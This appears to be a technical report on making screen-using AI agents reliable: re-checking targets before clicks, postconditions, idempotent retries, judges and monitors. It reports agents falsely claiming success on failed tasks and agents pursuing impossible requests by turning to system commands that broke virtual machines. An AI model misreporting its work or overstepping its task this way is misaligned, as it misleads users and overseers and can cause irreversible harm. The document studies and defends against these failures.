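
### The argument for a fresh check

The case for re-reading rests on four premises:

1. A coordinate specifies a point on the screen and does not identify the control there.
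2. The control at that point can change between the screenshot and the click.
3. The old screenshot contains no information about whether it has changed.
4. Some clicks, such as one that sends a payment, have consequences that the agent can't reverse.

It follows that the harness should get fresh information about the target before a consequential click.

The third premise holds even when the model reads the screenshot perfectly, so it is easy to overlook. A developer may have good reason to expect a particular window to stay still, such as a settings dialog that loads nothing from the network, but that knowledge doesn't come from the screenshot and doesn't rule out a notification from another program. The fourth premise limits the conclusion, because if a wrong click only opens the wrong menu, the agent can close it and try again.

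A small test in *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on remote devices, illustrates the third premise. The system has a guard that can reject an action if the agent planned it from a version of the page that a newer snapshot has replaced. In the test, the guard rejected both such actions. When the page had changed but nothing had taken a new snapshot, both outdated actions went through, just as they did without the guard. Two attempts per condition are too few to establish a success rate, but the guard clearly failed because it relies on version numbers, which don't reflect a change until something reads the page again.

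### Time, faster models and element actions

Checking every click slows the agent down only slightly. A simple comparison of two screenshots takes about 0.1 seconds, or 1.5% of the average 6.51-second gap measured for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 50 clicks, this adds about 5 seconds.

Chen and Wang updated only the outdated part of an action, such as the position of a click, without consulting the model again. The update took a median of 1.2 milliseconds. Calling the model again is much slower, and the screen can change during that call too. In one of their tasks, a banner pushed a button down while Qwen3.8-27B was choosing its click. The original click missed the button in all 100 trials, and the updated click hit it in all 100. Updating a login code that had changed once was equally successful.

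Some checks need a model, but the harness can reserve them for the few clicks that matter most. *Coati* (Ying, Shi et al., 2026) describes an Android agent that runs an extra check before it taps a button labelled "submit", "send", "pay" or similar. A small, fast model checks whether the screenshot shows every value the task requires. If the user asked for three copies and the order form says two, the agent reconsiders before submitting. Such buttons are rare, so the check adds only about one fast model call per task. The screen can change during that call, so the harness should compare it once more before tapping.

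Faster models would still benefit from the check. In the earlier example, where a relevant change arrives every five minutes on average, a model that answers in 0.57 seconds still has a 9% chance of meeting at least one change over 50 actions. A slow model with a good check can have a lower risk, because only the time between the check and the click matters. Speed does help a model respond before a short-lived button or message disappears.

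The third objection is partly correct, because element actions do solve the problem for many layout changes. But in the browser study by Jiang and colleagues, element actions did not protect against changed prices or expired codes, so the harness still has to check the information around the button.

### A procedure for checking the target

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay invoice 4117, a bill for $480 from Maria Lopez. The invoice is in a list with a Pay button in every row, and the model chooses the button at (1100, 420). A careful harness could then proceed as follows:

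1. **Store the target.** The harness saves the button's name, role, window and rectangle, along with a small piece of the screenshot around it. It also saves the text that distinguishes this button from the others ("4117, Maria Lopez") and the data that the decision depends on, here the amount and the recipient's account.
2. **Capture again.** Just before the click, it takes a new screenshot and, where possible, reads the accessibility tree or DOM again.
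3. **Locate the target.** It searches for the stored invoice and its Pay button, not for whatever is now at the old position. If there is no match, or more than one, it stops.
4. **Run a hit test.** It confirms that a click at the target's current position would reach the Pay button.
5. **Compare the data.** It checks that the amount is still $480 and the account is the same.
6. **Act or plan again.** If everything matches, it clicks at once. Otherwise, it sends the new observation to the model.

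Each check catches changes that the others would miss.

| Check | A change it catches | A change that can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the target | A new invoice arrives and pushes 4117 down one row | A notification covers the Pay button |
| Hit test | The notification, or an invisible layer that takes clicks | The amount changes from $480 to $840 |
| Comparing the data | The new amount | A change on the server that the page doesn't show |

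Chen and Wang divide the possible responses to a change in the target into keeping the action, updating it and making a new decision. If invoice 4117 has moved down by 36 pixels, the harness can move the click by the same amount. If the supplier has raised the bill to $840, the agent has to reconsider whether to pay it. A purchase with a $600 limit needs no new decision if the price rises from $500 to $520, so the harness should store the limit as well as the price.

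Some of these steps are harder without an accessibility tree. On a remote desktop, the harness can search the new screenshot for the stored image of the button and use text recognition to read the invoice number. A hit test on the local computer returns only the remote-desktop window, so it can't show which control inside that window would receive the click.

### Stale references and reused rows

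An element reference can stop working even though the element looks the same on screen. Many programs refresh part of an interface by deleting its elements and creating identical ones. If a Pay button is replaced this way, using the old reference causes an error. The harness can then read the page again, so this failure is usually harmless.

A reused list row is more dangerous because it causes no error. After a scroll, the row object that held invoice 4117 may hold invoice 4135. The button would still be the same object and still be named "Pay", so checking either would not reveal the change. The harness also has to compare the invoice number in the row with the intended one.

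A description can go wrong in a similar way. If the user sorts the list, "the third Pay button" can refer to a different invoice, while "the Pay button in the row for invoice 4117" still refers to the same one.

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop system that checks both references and coordinates before acting. For an element action, it finds the referenced element again, confirms its identity and checks that the action is possible. If the element is missing, replaced or ambiguous, the system sends no input and doesn't substitute another element with a similar name. It repeats the check before every action in a batch, since the first action may replace the target of the second.

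Before a coordinate action, the system compares the current window layout with the layout at the last screenshot, including the desktop size, the visible windows, their stacking order, the active window and the windows at the target point. If the layout has changed, the system blocks the click and returns a fresh screenshot. This would detect a chat window opening over the Save button. It would probably not detect a carousel turning or a price changing inside a web page, because neither changes the window layout.

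With GPT-6 Astra, the system had an average task score of 72.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test with longer tasks, compared with 68.8% for another interface that also offers element actions. This difference doesn't measure the checks' value. Wang and colleagues tested the system without its visual tools, accessibility tools or written instructions, but those comparisons don't isolate the checks either.

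### Comparing the screen before a click

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* proposes a method called Pre-execution UI State Verification (PUSV), which needs no second model call. It takes a new screenshot just before a click and cancels the click if any of three comparisons finds a change:

- **Around the target.** PUSV compares a 160 × 160 pixel patch centred on the click with the same patch in the original screenshot. It uses a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and falls as shapes and contrast differ. A score below 0.92 cancels the click.
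- **Across the screen.** It counts the pixels outside the patch whose brightness has changed noticeably. More than 0.2% cancels the click.
- **In the window list.** It looks for new windows with words such as "security", "alert" or "warning" in their titles.

In the main test, with Claude Opus 4.6, PUSV stopped the click in all 180 trials where the screen visibly changed. The changes were banners, dialogs and windows that opened over the screen or the target. The whole check took less than 0.1 seconds, about half of it spent capturing the screen.

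The 180 stops include some that an ordinary user wouldn't want. In 45 trials, the change was a banner in the corner of the screen, away from the target. When the same trials were run without PUSV, no click landed on the banner. Stopping the click makes sense if the banner might be a warning, but a new-email notification of the same size would also stop it.

PUSV caught almost none of the changes that left the pixels identical. In 45 trials, an invisible layer on a web page covered a button and would have received the click instead. PUSV stopped only one of these clicks, because an unrelated browser animation had changed 0.4% of the screen. A hit test inside the page should find such a layer because it looks for the element that would receive the click. It would not detect that a button that looked the same now submitted its form to a different address. The study suggests comparing the DOM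 as well, but didn't test this.

PUSV could easily miss a changed price, even though the change is visible. Suppose a price changes from $500 to $700, and the changed digit is 12 pixels wide and 20 high. If the price is more than 80 pixels to the left of the click, it is outside the patch, and at most 240 pixels change. That is about 0.01% of a 1920 × 1080 screen, far below the limit. Even inside the patch, the digit affects only a few per cent of the area, so the average similarity would probably stay above 0.92. The procedure above therefore compares the price itself.

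### Thresholds and false alarms

The study reports no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. If the true rate were 9.5% per click, 30 trials would still have a 5% chance of producing none, so the result can't rule out a rate near 10%. At that rate, a task with 50 clicks would have about five needless stops. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a false alarm.

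An animation stopped one of the 45 clicks, which is evidence that the true false-alarm rate is above zero, and according to the study this would happen in ordinary use. It also happened once in 45 trials with each of the other two models tested. At a rate of one in 45, a 50-click task has about a 67% chance of at least one false alarm. All the trials used the same simple checkout page, so the rate could be quite different on a busy desktop.

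Even small changes can exceed the whole-screen limit. On a 1920 × 1080 display, 0.2% is about 4,150 pixels, or roughly a 64 × 64 square. A 160 × 90 video preview would exceed the limit if 29% of its pixels changed noticeably. A blinking cursor changes the same few pixels each time, but in a terminal that keeps printing new lines, the changed area grows while the model is processing.

The patch threshold of 0.92 leaves less room for error than the study claims. The study reports a margin of at least 0.28 between the threshold and the harmful changes used to set it, which scored 0.632 and 0.540. In later tests, harmful changes scored as high as 0.89, only 0.03 below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.88 to avoid false alarms would have let that change through. Ordinary changes scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so the threshold separated them from harmful ones in these tests, but a window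 that closely resembled the one it covered could score above 0.92 and go undetected.

False alarms affect whether it is worth checking every click. Suppose a wrong click takes 20 seconds to undo and the target changes before 1.2% of clicks. A check that catches every change then saves an average of 0.24 seconds per click but takes 0.1 seconds to run. If one check in 45 is a false alarm and planning again takes 6.51 seconds, false alarms add about 0.14 seconds per click, and the check saves no time overall. On these assumptions, it hardly matters whether the harness checks a menu click. Checking is clearly worthwhile for a payment, where a mistake could do much more harm than a 20-second delay.

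A harness can reduce false alarms by comparing only the parts of the screen that affect the action. To pay invoice 4117, it needs to check the invoice's row and anything covering the button, but it can ignore a video in another window. A whole-screen comparison is still useful when the harness can't determine which parts are relevant, or as a first check that triggers a closer one instead of cancelling the click.

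### Monitoring a page while the model thinks

Jiang and colleagues use the browser itself to detect changes. Their monitor starts when the agent observes a page and runs while the model chooses an action. One browser feature records elements that the page adds or removes, changes to text, and changes to important attributes such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. Another reports when a visible element changes size. Just before the action, the harness checks the record and, if it contains any change, cancels the action and alerts the user.

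This monitor can detect the price change that PUSV would miss, because it records the text directly. It also cancels the action after a temporary change, such as an advertisement that appears and disappears while the model is processing, even if the page has returned to its original state. PUSV would let that click proceed because it compares only the old and new screenshots. In one PUSV trial, the study counted a click as a miss even though the covering window had closed by itself before the check.

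The researchers added the monitor to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of their 14 test cases ten times. The agent acted on outdated information in every case without the monitor, and in none of the 140 runs with it. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference, as expected from the third premise, because a warning doesn't give the agent a newer view of the page.

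These results count a cancelled action as a success, so they don't show that the agent could finish its tasks. Two of the cases used live price pages that update every few seconds, while the model needed 5 to 15 seconds for a typical step. On such a page, the monitor would cancel almost every action. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses, but they give no false-alarm rate. Limiting the monitor to the target and the data the agent used should help, though the harness would need to identify that data.

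The monitor also can't detect a chat window in front of the browser or changes inside a frame from another site. It may miss an element that moves without changing size, unless the page also makes a change that the monitor records. For desktop work, a harness would need to combine the monitor with a check of the windows. NightWatch, the screen-watching system by Su and colleagues, isn't limited to the browser and can also cancel a pending action.

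### Checking the target and the stated reason

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, propose checking whether a click looks permissible, rather than whether the screen has changed. Their check has two channels. The image channel takes a small crop of the screenshot around the click and finds the most similar example in a collection of permitted and forbidden controls. The text channel does the same with the model's stated reason for the click. If the closest match in either channel is a forbidden example, the harness blocks the click.

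The text channel, which checks the agent's stated reason, and the image channel catch different mistakes. If the stated reason is to acknowledge an alert but the click is aimed at a button that resets passwords, only the image reveals the error. A Send button looks the same whether the agent is sending a weekly report or confidential files, so only the stated reason can distinguish them. In 20 tests with neutral buttons like this, the text channel identified all ten dangerous actions and the image channel identified none.

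The check takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so speed is unlikely to be a problem. Its errors are more serious. On 260 screenshots of professional software, the best version caught 87.4% of simulated clicks on the wrong element and allowed 88.8% of correct ones, which means it would block about six of every 50 correct clicks. Small toolbar icons caused many of the errors. The collections of examples also have to suit the software. When the researchers used dangerous instructions from one test to judge instructions in another, the check blocked every safe instruction.

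Liu and colleagues list changes between the screenshot and the click as one cause of mistaken actions, but don't include them in what they say their check covers. If the crop comes from the original screenshot, it still shows the old button after the screen has changed. Taking the crop from a fresh capture would catch a harmless button that had turned into a forbidden one, but not Save turning into Cancel if both were on the permitted list. The method is therefore better at blocking dangerous actions than at confirming that the target is unchanged, and a harness could use both kinds of check.

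### The gap that remains

No check can remove the gap, because the harness needs a moment to send the click after comparing the screen. In the earlier example, the 6.51-second gap gives a 66% chance of at least one change over 50 actions. If the check catches every earlier change and leaves a gap of 0.1 seconds, the agent is exposed for 5 seconds in total, and the chance of acting on a changed screen falls to about 1.7%.

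That figure depends heavily on how many changes the check detects.

| Share of earlier changes that the check misses | Chance of at least one undetected change over 50 actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 21% |
| All (no useful check) | 66% |

Even a fairly small gap in what the check compares therefore matters more than the last tenth of a second of delay. If the check is already fast, a developer would usually gain more by making it compare the price or recipient than by speeding it up further.

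Jiang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.13 seconds between their final check and the action, which would give about 2.1% over 50 actions in this example. They also tested changes deliberately timed to fall in that gap. The agent acted on the changed page in 2 of 1,000 trials with a fixed delay and in 3 of another 1,000 with random delays. This is strong evidence that the gap is hard to hit when the model's response time is unpredictable.

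However, changes that the agent triggers don't happen at random. Moving the pointer onto a button can open a menu or a preview over it, and this happens after the check if the harness moves the pointer and clicks in one command. The harness can avoid this by moving the pointer first, checking the target and then pressing the mouse button. The check has to allow for the highlight that many buttons show under the pointer, or it will register as a change.

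## Checking that the action worked

A click on Save can pass every check the harness makes before sending it and still leave the document unsaved. The disk may be full, the server may reject the change, or the editor may write the file to a different folder. The agent can only find this out afterwards, and some of the evidence will be misleading.

### From the click to the saved file

Four things have to happen before the user gets what they asked for. An agent can mistake any of the first three for the fourth, and a log can mislabel any of them as the fourth.

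| Fact | Saving a document | Sending a message | Placing an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness sent the input | The mouse function returned without an error | The keyboard function sent the Enter key | The mouse function returned without an error |
| The intended control received it | The click reached Save, not a window covering it | The text box for Maria Lopez had keyboard focus | The click reached Place Order, not an advertisement |
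| The interface responded | The dialog closed | The message appeared in the conversation | The page showed "Thank you" |
| The software reached the intended state | The file contains the new text | Maria's account has received the message once | The shop has one order with the right items, price and address |

A program can appear to have completed an action that is still pending or has failed. A messaging program may display a message as soon as the user presses Enter, then hold it in a queue because the connection is down. An editor may close its save dialog before a write to a network drive fails. The intended result can also occur without the agent's action, as when the editor saves the file automatically before the agent clicks anything.

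Coding agents make a similar mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identifies 56 claims in which an agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the software worked. One agent reported that a program should start normally, although its test had never run the program's actual services.

### Writing a postcondition

A postcondition is a statement that must be true after an action if the action had its intended effect. For a save, "The file report.docx exists" is a poor postcondition because the file may have existed before the click. "The file report.docx in the Invoices folder contains the new total of $480" is better, as long as it was false before the click.

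A postcondition should also cover what must not change. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) scores agents this way. In one task, the agent has to mark five unread invoice emails as read. It fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and one unrelated message.

For a message, the postcondition could be that Maria's conversation contains the text exactly once, since a check for at least one copy would accept a duplicate. For an order, it could be that the account has one new order for three printer cartridges, at no more than $60, going to the office. The harness should store the postcondition before the click, so that the model can't later change it to match whatever the screen shows.

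### Evidence from the screen, the record and the server

An unchanged screen is the weakest evidence of whether an action worked. The click may have done nothing, but many programs save a file without any visible response, and others respond after the harness has taken its screenshot. *Lost in Recovery* gives the example of a hidden configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays the same. An agent that clicks again whenever the screen doesn't change will sometimes repeat an action that worked.

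A visible confirmation is better, but it shows only that the interface responded. Yin and colleagues tested how much agents trust such responses by changing websites so that a request appeared to succeed while the server stored nothing. Six agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed 70% of 504 runs with these forged responses. The same agents failed about 44% of the full set of tasks on unmodified websites, so the forgery didn't cause all of those failures. An agent could have found the problem by rereading the relevant page.

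Reopening the record tests whether the change lasted and catches a confirmation that appeared too early. The agent can close and reopen the document, reload the conversation, or find the order in the account's history. The check can still mislead if the program reopens a copy from its cache, or if the agent opens a similar record, such as last month's order for the same cartridges.

A direct check, which reads the file from disk or queries the server through an API, is usually the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on how the interface displays the result. But it has to examine the right copy and the right property. The file on a laptop's disk may be correct while the shared copy is still out of date, and a check of the modification time would pass even if the agent had saved the wrong text.

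### An order with no confirmation

Suppose an agent clicks Place Order for the cartridges, and 30 seconds later the page shows "Something went wrong. Please try again." Either the request never reached the shop, or the shop stored the order but its reply was lost. The page looks the same in both cases. Clicking again buys the cartridges twice if the shop stored the first order, and once if it didn't.

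The agent should therefore look up the order before retrying:

1. Before the original click, it notes which orders the account already has.
2. After the error, it leaves the checkout page alone and opens the order history in a new tab, because reloading the checkout page may submit the order again.
3. It looks for a new order with the right items and address. If it finds one, it records the order number and stops.
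4. If it finds nothing, it waits and looks again, since the shop may still be processing the order. It can also look for a confirmation email.
5. If there is still no order, it tries once more or asks the user, depending on how costly a duplicate would be.

An empty order history is weaker evidence than an order number, but it is still useful. Suppose that the order was stored in half of all cases where the confirmation is lost, and that 95% of stored orders appear in the history within five minutes. If the history is still empty after five minutes, the chance that an order exists falls from 50% to 0.025 ÷ 0.525, or about 5%.

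### Actions that are safe to repeat

Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a quantity to 3 is idempotent, but pressing a plus button three times isn't, because an agent that loses track and repeats all three presses will add six items. Saving the same text to the same file is normally idempotent, while sending a message or placing an order isn't.

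Clicking a checkbox repeatedly often causes errors because each click reverses the last one. In a failed image-editing task reported in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), the agent wrote that it might be toggling the same checkboxes repeatedly, then declared the task done. A harness can make this action safe to repeat by reading the box's state first and clicking only if it is wrong.

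A shop can make an order safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a unique code that the page sends with each request. If the server receives the same code twice, it returns the existing order instead of creating another. A screen agent usually can't see whether a shop does this. Even if the shop does, going back to the basket and starting again may produce a new code, and the server will then treat the request as a new order.

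Even an idempotent action is safe to repeat only if nobody else has changed the data since the first attempt. If the agent sets a price to $480, a colleague corrects it to $840, and the agent repeats its action, it overwrites the correction.

### How errors add up over 50 steps

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 steps succeed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Checking each result can raise this considerably. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds and *d* the share of errors that the check detects. If the agent can retry a detected error once without harm, the chance that a step ends correctly is

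*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*

With *p* = 0.98 and *d* = 0.9, this is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98, or 99.764%. Over 50 steps, the chance that every step succeeds rises to about 89%.

| Share of errors detected | Chance that all 50 steps end correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 89% |
| All | 98% |

The calculation doesn't hold if an error is irreversible. Suppose one of the 50 steps is a payment that the agent can't take back. The overall success rate falls only from 89% to 87%, but the agent has a 2% chance of making a wrong payment however good its check is. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a local mistake in live software can result in a deleted file or an unintended transfer.

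Retrying after a failed check helps less when errors are correlated. If the harness converts coordinates wrongly, the second click will miss in the same way as the first. If half of all errors persist in this way, a 90% detection rate gives only a 57% chance of complete success. Detection can also fail for the same reason as the action, since a model that misread an icon may misread the result too.

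Repeated runs show how strong such correlation can be. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. The same agent's average success rate in the study's three-run baseline was 57.6%. If every attempt independently had a 57.6% chance of success, the agent would succeed at least once on nearly every task and all ten times on only 0.4%. Instead, it solved some tasks every time and failed all ten attempts on about 22%, where retrying did not help.

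The formula also leaves out false alarms. A check that rejects 5% of correct steps would cause two or three needless retries in a 50-step task. Repeating a save causes only a small delay, but repeating an order creates a duplicate.

### False claims of success

Kumar and colleagues tested a desktop agent based on Alibaba's model Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 OSWorld tasks. It fully solved 290, but claimed success on 64 of the 71 tasks it failed. The agent had a command for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls.

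A developer also needs to know what share of the agent's success claims are true. This agent claimed success 331 times, and 267 of those claims (80.7%) were true. For UI-TARS-1.5, a weaker agent on the same tasks, 44.9% were true. A success claim is less likely to be true when it comes from an agent that fails more often, even if that agent claims success just as readily as a stronger one.

On Yin and colleagues' altered websites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. Every run included a deliberate obstacle, so this range doesn't apply to ordinary browsing. The obstacles lowered people's success rate by only 10.0 percentage points on a first attempt at a sample of the tasks, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the six agents on the full set.

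Agents that write code instead of clicking also claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that these false claims made up 75.8% of failures on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated personal apps through code. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward agents more for reports that look complete than for admitting to unfinished work, but the study didn't test this explanation.

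### Self-checks, model judges and programs

| Checker | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The screen and its own history | It tends to repeat its original misunderstanding |
| A separate model | Screenshots, actions and any other records it receives | The agent's account may persuade it |
| A program | A file, database or server | It tests only the conditions that somebody wrote down |

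An agent can check its own work without an extra system, and it can catch many simple failures by rereading a saved record. But its final report may leave out doubts it had earlier. In Kumar and colleagues' test, 83% of failed runs contained phrases such as "different approach" or "not working", compared with 45% of successful ones. Failed runs were longer, which explains some of the difference.

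A separate model that didn't choose the actions can judge the result. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* that their judge of completed tasks agreed with people 90% of the time. If a judge were right about 90% of both true and false claims, it would reject about 58 of the 64 false claims in Kumar and colleagues' test. It would also reject about 27 of the 267 true ones, so nearly a third of its rejections would be wrong. Such a judge can help decide which results need another look, but its rejection alone is a poor reason to resend a payment.

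Judges also have weaknesses that an average hides. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) tested seven vision-language models as judges and found that they lacked visual reasoning and knowledge of the software. General models did better than those specialised for computer use, and combining several judgements improved reliability. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges take a confident closing message as evidence of success. A developer could therefore hide that message from the judge and provide the postcondition and the reopened record instead.

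The judge also needs enough evidence. Kumar and colleagues found that judging from a single screenshot was ineffective. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge command output and action logs as well as screenshots, because agents often use commands that leave little trace on the screen. GPT-5.5 then scored 85.0% on a desktop test where its official score was 45.1%. But the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra evidence.

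A program is the best choice for checking the result when the harness can read the file or server, because it gives the same answer every time and can't be persuaded. But it misses whatever its author didn't think to check. For example, a program that checks only whether five emails are marked as read will miss a sixth that was marked too. When an application can be accessed only through the screen, the best available check is probably to have a separate model inspect the record after it has been reopened.

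Kumar and colleagues monitored the agent's behavior instead of examining the result. Their monitor flags a run when it accumulates unusual signs, such as long reasoning, surprising screens and repeated changes of approach. It caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, and wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful runs. Passing flagged tasks to a stronger planning model raised the number solved from 290 to 305. Once a run was over, the amount of text the agent had produced predicted failure almost as well as the monitor did, so a developer without a monitor can start by reviewing unusually long runs.

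### Noticing an error and repairing it

Agents often fail to repair an error even after they notice it. Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs on long desktop tasks and restarted each agent at points up to 25 steps after its mistake, without warning it about the mistake. In one of these runs, a user asked Kimi-K3 to order his usual meal from a restaurant. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and wrongly reported at step 43 that it had finished.

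The table shows each agent's lowest and highest results across the six restart points. The first column comes from shorter tasks without an inherited error. Both completion columns use the best of three attempts.

| Agent | Completed from a clean start | Noticed the earlier error | Completed after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
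| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

Overall, the agents succeeded in 15.6% of runs where they noticed the error and 12.2% of runs where they didn't. They often identified a problem but left the wrong data in place or corrected only some of its effects. Each agent attempted only tasks it had already failed, so the success rates are lower than they would be on a fresh selection of tasks. Claude's figures also seem to be based on few cases, since 7.7% would fit one success in 13.

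Bu and colleagues obtained higher figures with shorter tasks and more recent mistakes. The best model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, detected 65.4% of errors. It completed 46.1% of tasks when it took control one step after the error, and 33.5% when it took control five steps after. Planning mistakes were harder to repair than misplaced clicks.

Early checks matter because later steps build on any mistake. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues studied, the error became apparent a median of 17 steps after the agent made it. Of the errors that became apparent at all, 60% did so only at the last step. The 89% figure above depends on the assumption that the agent detects an error before the next step. Checking a postcondition for each important intermediate result, such as the recipient or the quantity, would bring agents closer to detecting errors that early.

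Returning to the point just before a mistake can save work. *Lost in Recovery* tested this on tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed. When the agent had only a few more attempts, resuming from an earlier state worked better than starting again. But the test setup restored that state for the agent, which is often impossible on a live website. Agents rarely went back by themselves. They succeeded more than ten times as often when explicitly told to restore a particular earlier state, though a poor attempt could make matters worse.

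### When to stop and ask a person

Agents tend to keep trying even when a task can't succeed. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) included 30 contradictory or impossible requests in a test called BLIND-ACT. Nine models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, pursued such goals in 87.4% of cases on average and fully carried out the undesired action in 28.9%. The second figure is low partly because nearly half the requests were impossible. When asked to reserve 20,000 gigabytes of disk space for swap memory, some agents failed in the settings window and turned to system commands, which sometimes left the virtual computer unable to start.

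A check before the first action can prevent some of this. Kumar and colleagues' agent first inspects files, windows and settings without changing anything. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones.

Asking the user can also work better than retrying when the instruction is unclear. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave agents up to five retries after a failure. The GPT-5 agent's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5% when it was told only that it had failed, and to 73.0% when a simulated user explained what was wrong. The simulated user could see how the test scored the task, so a real person's answer might help less.

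An agent should stop and ask in these situations:

- It can't determine whether an irreversible action took effect.
- The same step has failed twice in the same way.
- Two good sources of evidence disagree, such as a confirmation email and an empty order history.
- The request contradicts itself, or the agent would have to guess a recipient, an amount or an account.

When the agent asks the user how to proceed, it should say what it did and what it found. "I clicked Place Order at 10:00, the page showed an error, and no order had appeared by 10:05" lets the user decide quickly, whereas "The order failed" could lead the user to place it again.

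Whether to ask also depends on how much a mistake would cost. If there is a 5% chance that the first order went through, repeating a $60 order loses $3 on average, even if the shop accepts no returns. Repeating a $4,800 payment at the same odds loses $240 on average, which justifies interrupting someone for two minutes.
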